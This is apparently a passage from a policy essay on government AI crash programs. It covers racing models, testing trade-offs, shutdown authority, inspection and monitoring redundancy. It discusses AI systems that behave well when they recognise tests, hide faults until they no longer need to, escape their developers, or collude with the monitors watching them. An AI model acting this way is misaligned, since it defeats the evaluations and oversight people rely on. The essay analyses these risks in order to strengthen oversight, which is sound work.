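American companies are clearly competing to release better AI, but it is less clear whether governments are racing toward superintelligence. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* describes a contest between the United States and China, while *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Kritik Bakis, 2026) reports disagreement over whether China is determined to beat the United States to the most advanced AI. In *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, Singh (2026) criticizes a January 2026 memo for assuming an arms race when nobody outside the companies can measure who is ahead. Satellites cannot detect better training methods the way they could count missile silos.

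Racing can also speed up the rival. Kokotajlo argues that Chinese AI progress largely follows American progress, so an American slowdown would slow China too. If he is right, a crash program would soon lose some of the lead it gained.

A defensive program also has a deadline unrelated to China, because it must be ready before attackers gain dangerous AI abilities or an AI escapes from its developer. In July 2026, OpenAI's own models attacked Hugging Face. A government should state which threat sets the deadline and what evidence would change it. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a division to track rivals' progress, much as Alsos did. Its findings would need to trigger a review of the schedule, which the Alsos findings never did.

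### A model of racing

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how competition could lead teams to neglect safety. Their model has four variables:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, from 0 (a team does not mind if another succeeds) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).
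- µ is the importance of skill. Each team's capability, *c*, is a random number between 0 and µ, so a high µ means that cutting corners gains relatively little.

The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI. That AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0.

Take two teams that are bitter enemies, with *e* = 1 and µ = 1, and suppose that neither knows how capable it or its rival is. If one of them lowers its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01 / µ, or 0.01. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, which here is just *s*, so it gains 0.01*s*. But half the time it would have won anyway, and its AI is now 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster, which costs 0.005. The gain and the cost balance when *s* = 0.5. At that point neither team can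 do better by changing its safety level alone, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. In general,

*s* = µ / (*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

The table applies this formula and the paper's formulas for better-informed teams.

| Teams, enmity, importance of skill | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
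| 5 teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The race becomes more dangerous as teams learn more about their capabilities. A team that knows it is weak can hope to win only by cutting precautions. If every team also knows its rivals' capabilities, the leader cuts its precautions until the runner-up no longer finds it worthwhile to compete, so a close race is especially dangerous.

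In the model, reducing enmity between teams or making skill more important never increases the risk, however much the teams know. Adding teams usually increases the risk, but can reduce it when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because a larger group is more likely to include a strong team that has no need to take risks.

The result about information depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Every team knows that it is in a race, so no team can learn, as the Allies did in 1944, that a feared rival has dropped out. Teams also cannot inspect each other and enforce an agreement, which the transparency in Plan A is meant to allow. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make trust harder to build.

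The model also assumes that safety always slows teams down, that teams know how safe their AI is, and that only the winner matters. The first assumption did not hold on the Manhattan Project, where contractors worked faster once they had safety lines. The percentages are therefore not forecasts. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses a different model and finds that adding shared dangers to the race could create conditions for cooperation.

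### When to test for another month

Suppose, using invented numbers, that officials have a defensive AI with a 10 percent chance of malfunctioning badly if they install it today. Another month of testing would lower the chance to 4 percent but leave the country undefended for that month. A malfunction would do $50 billion of damage and leave the country undefended for a month while engineers fixed the AI. An attack would do $200 billion of damage unless the defense was working.

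If *p* is the chance of an attack in any month, the expected losses in billions of dollars are

installing now: 0.10 × 50 + 0.10 × 200*p* = 5 + 20*p*

testing first: 0.04 × 50 + 200*p* + 0.04 × 200*p* = 2 + 208*p*.

Waiting wins when *p* is below 3/188, or about 1.6 percent.

| Chance of attack per month | Loss if installed now | Loss if tested first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $5.1 billion | $3.0 billion | Test |
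| 1.6% | $5.3 billion | $5.3 billion | Either |
| 5% | $6.0 billion | $12.4 billion | Install |
| 20% | $9.0 billion | $43.6 billion | Install |

If officials believe the chance of an attack is 5 percent when it is really 0.5 percent, they will install the system too early, at an extra expected loss of $2.1 billion. If they believe it is 0.5 percent when it is really 5 percent, the extra expected loss is $6.4 billion, so under these assumptions underestimating the threat is worse.

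The answer changes if a malfunction would be very hard to recover from. Once the damage from a malfunction exceeds about $3.1 trillion, nearly 16 times the damage from an attack, testing is better even if an attack is certain. Some losses, such as permanently losing control of an AI, may not have a sensible price. Cibralic (2026), in *The Strategist's Dilemma*, argues that catastrophic and irreversible risks should limit which strategies are permissible before leaders weigh national interests against other considerations.

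The case for testing is also stronger when faults are hidden. Suppose a fault would leave people unprotected until somebody discovered it 16 months from now. With a 10% chance of a fault, installing the system immediately would leave them unprotected for an average of 0.10 × 16 = 1.6 months. If a month of testing first lowered that chance to 4%, they would be unprotected for an average of 1 + 0.04 × 15 = 1.6 months, so testing would not reduce their protection on average.

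Officials may also have a third choice, as website owners did during the PHP emergency. For the first month, they could let the AI recommend repairs but require a person to approve each one. Suppose this gives half the protection and reduces the damage from a malfunction to $5 billion. If testing continues and the full system follows a month later, the expected loss is

0.10 × 5 + 0.55 × 200*p* + 2 + 8*p* = 2.5 + 118*p*.

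This is the best of the three choices when the monthly chance of an attack is between about 0.6 and 2.6 percent.

### Who could stop the program

In past crash programs, people who saw the danger often could not stop the work. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or reject major decisions. Both staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and staff could dissent anonymously through a representative. As an example of how to get warnings to the top quickly, Hastings-Woodhouse cites CRITIC, a government system for urgent intelligence messages. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

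Even when an alert arrives quickly, someone must be ready to act on it, as OpenAI learned in September 2026, when an alert came within minutes but the shutdown took hours. *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026) proposes laws that define in advance when the government may shut down dangerous computing. Judges and Congress would review each shutdown afterwards, and the order would expire automatically. The paper also recommends that the government test the shutdown system before a crisis. Cutting power from the grid would not be enough, because data centers have backup generators.

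Shutting down a defensive AI would be harder than halting a vaccine trial. If the defense is built on the same kind of model as the attacker, a shared flaw could be a reason to stop both, but stopping the defense would remove the protection. Copies of the defense may also be running in thousands of places outside the developer's control. A board would need authority over installed systems as well as training, and users would need a simpler defense to fall back on.

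### Inspecting a secret project

The Manhattan Project turned most outside inspectors away, and its own staff could not always foresee the hazards of secret research. A national AI project would have similar reasons for secrecy. But a thief could run a stolen copy of an AI on ordinary AI chips, whereas a spy with stolen bomb designs would still have needed uranium or plutonium. Every inspector with full access would add to the risk of theft.

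Hastings-Woodhouse proposes internal auditors and a separate team to estimate catastrophic risks. The government could make these checks more independent by paying a small group of security-cleared inspectors through a body outside the project and choosing some of their tests without notice, much as the pollution study in Gujarat did. The inspectors could run the AI inside a secure site without taking a copy.

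Plan A goes further by making almost all AI research public and letting rival countries inspect each other's data centers. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, expects the monitoring technology to take one or two years to prepare and the inspectors to find about 98.5 percent of existing chips (Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing Plan A*, 2026). Publishing the research would make it harder to hide dangerous practices, but could also help people outside the agreement. Plan A relies on control of the chips to contain that risk.

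### Testing many copies at once

Operation Warp Speed saved time by paying for vaccine factories while trials were still running. An AI project could likewise build data centers and train operators during testing, and abandon that work if the system failed its tests. Testers can also run thousands of copies of an AI system at once, which a vaccine trial cannot do with a volunteer.

But the copies share the same faults, and an AI may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 1,000 tasks in real use. The formula for rare side effects puts the chance that 10,000 realistic tests would all miss the problem at e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. If the model recognizes 99.9 percent of the tests and behaves well in them, only about 10 tests are informative, and the chance rises to e^(−0.01), or 99 percent. More computing power would not help much unless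 testers also made the tests harder to recognize or learned to read the model's internal activity.

Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that a capable, misaligned AI might hide its faults until it no longer needed to. He also expects that developers will have to stop some training runs and restart them with different designs. He therefore doubts that a few months would be enough for safety research, even with help from expert-level AI. A company with a lead of two to nine months could use up that lead before learning whether its safety work had succeeded.

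### Keeping spare capacity

Hanford's extra fuel channels let engineers recover from a problem they had not predicted. Defenses against dangerous AI need similar reserves, such as computing power set aside for investigations, people who can run essential services by hand, and backups that no AI can alter. RAND argues that resilience becomes more important as AI risks grow more severe and spread more easily through connected systems.

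Because AI is easy to copy, a defense can seem to have more backup than it does. Suppose a monitor misses 10 percent of attacks. Two monitors that fail independently would both miss only 1 percent, but two copies of the same monitor might still miss 10 percent, like missile interceptors that share a fault. Larsen and colleagues propose having AIs with different origins watch one another, which helps only if the AIs are different enough. Models trained on similar data might share weaknesses, and the monitors might even cooperate with the AI they are supposed to watch, so at least one layer of defense should not depend on an AI model.

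### Deciding when to end the program

The swine flu vaccination program had no agreed point at which officials would reconsider the threat, and the Manhattan Project continued after the fear that started it had passed. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that a national AI project plan for its end from the beginning and remain willing to abandon rapid development if it cannot proceed safely. The project could set a date for deciding whether the original rival is still racing, whether safety research is keeping up and whether the defense is reducing successful attacks. Its emergency powers would lapse unless an outside body found good reasons to continue.

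Ending an AI program would not remove what it had made. Governments could dismantle a bomb and guard its plutonium, but they could not recall a stolen model or a published method. Larsen and colleagues would therefore rely more on larger computers than on new methods, because governments can switch off a data center. Under their proposal, the new data centers would be destroyed if the agreement collapsed, so nobody could resume the race with a much larger stock of chips.

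A slowdown also needs conditions for ending. Alexander warns that agreements break down over time, that a country could use hidden chips to build dangerous AI, and that better technology will eventually make such AI easier to train. Other dangers that AI might help prevent, such as pandemics, would continue. He thinks the pause could reasonably last decades, but not centuries.

### Objections to the historical analogies

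Nuclear analogies meant to inform the AI race may encourage it. "Manhattan Project" suggests a brilliant victory over a dangerous enemy, and people who use the phrase rarely mention the radioactive iodine that Hanford released over its neighbors. Gibbons also quotes an argument that releasing a powerful AI to the public has no nuclear equivalent. Both objections are fair, but they apply mainly to using one success as a model. Comparing several programs, including Mayak and the Cutter vaccine, gives much less reason to admire haste.

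Kokotajlo makes a more basic objection, that a country's nuclear weapons are far less dangerous to that country than superintelligence would be. Nearly every accident in the historical record left people able to investigate and try again. The main exception is the possible ignition of the atmosphere, which never happened. The record therefore cannot show that a program with irreversible risks would be acceptable. The accidents do show that capable organizations under pressure overlook ordinary dangers, which is a reason for more caution when they cannot recover from a mistake.

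Humanity's survival of past crash programs is also only weak evidence that racing is safe, because nobody would be left to record a program that had ended civilization. This matters most for the largest risks, and much less for findings about workplace injuries or vaccine side effects, where people survived to count the failures.

AI might also do safety research so quickly that lessons about human schedules no longer apply. Kokotajlo thinks that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each working at 100 times human speed, could plausibly solve the problem in a few years. The difficult part is ensuring that they are trustworthy. If people must check the work, their speed limits the program, as the shortage of experienced overseers did when biodefense laboratories multiplied. If other AIs check it, they may share the researchers' faults. An AI that finds a software flaw can often prove it by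 demonstrating an attack, so people can check the finding quickly and the program can safely move faster, but nobody has an equally simple test of whether a more capable AI will remain under human control.
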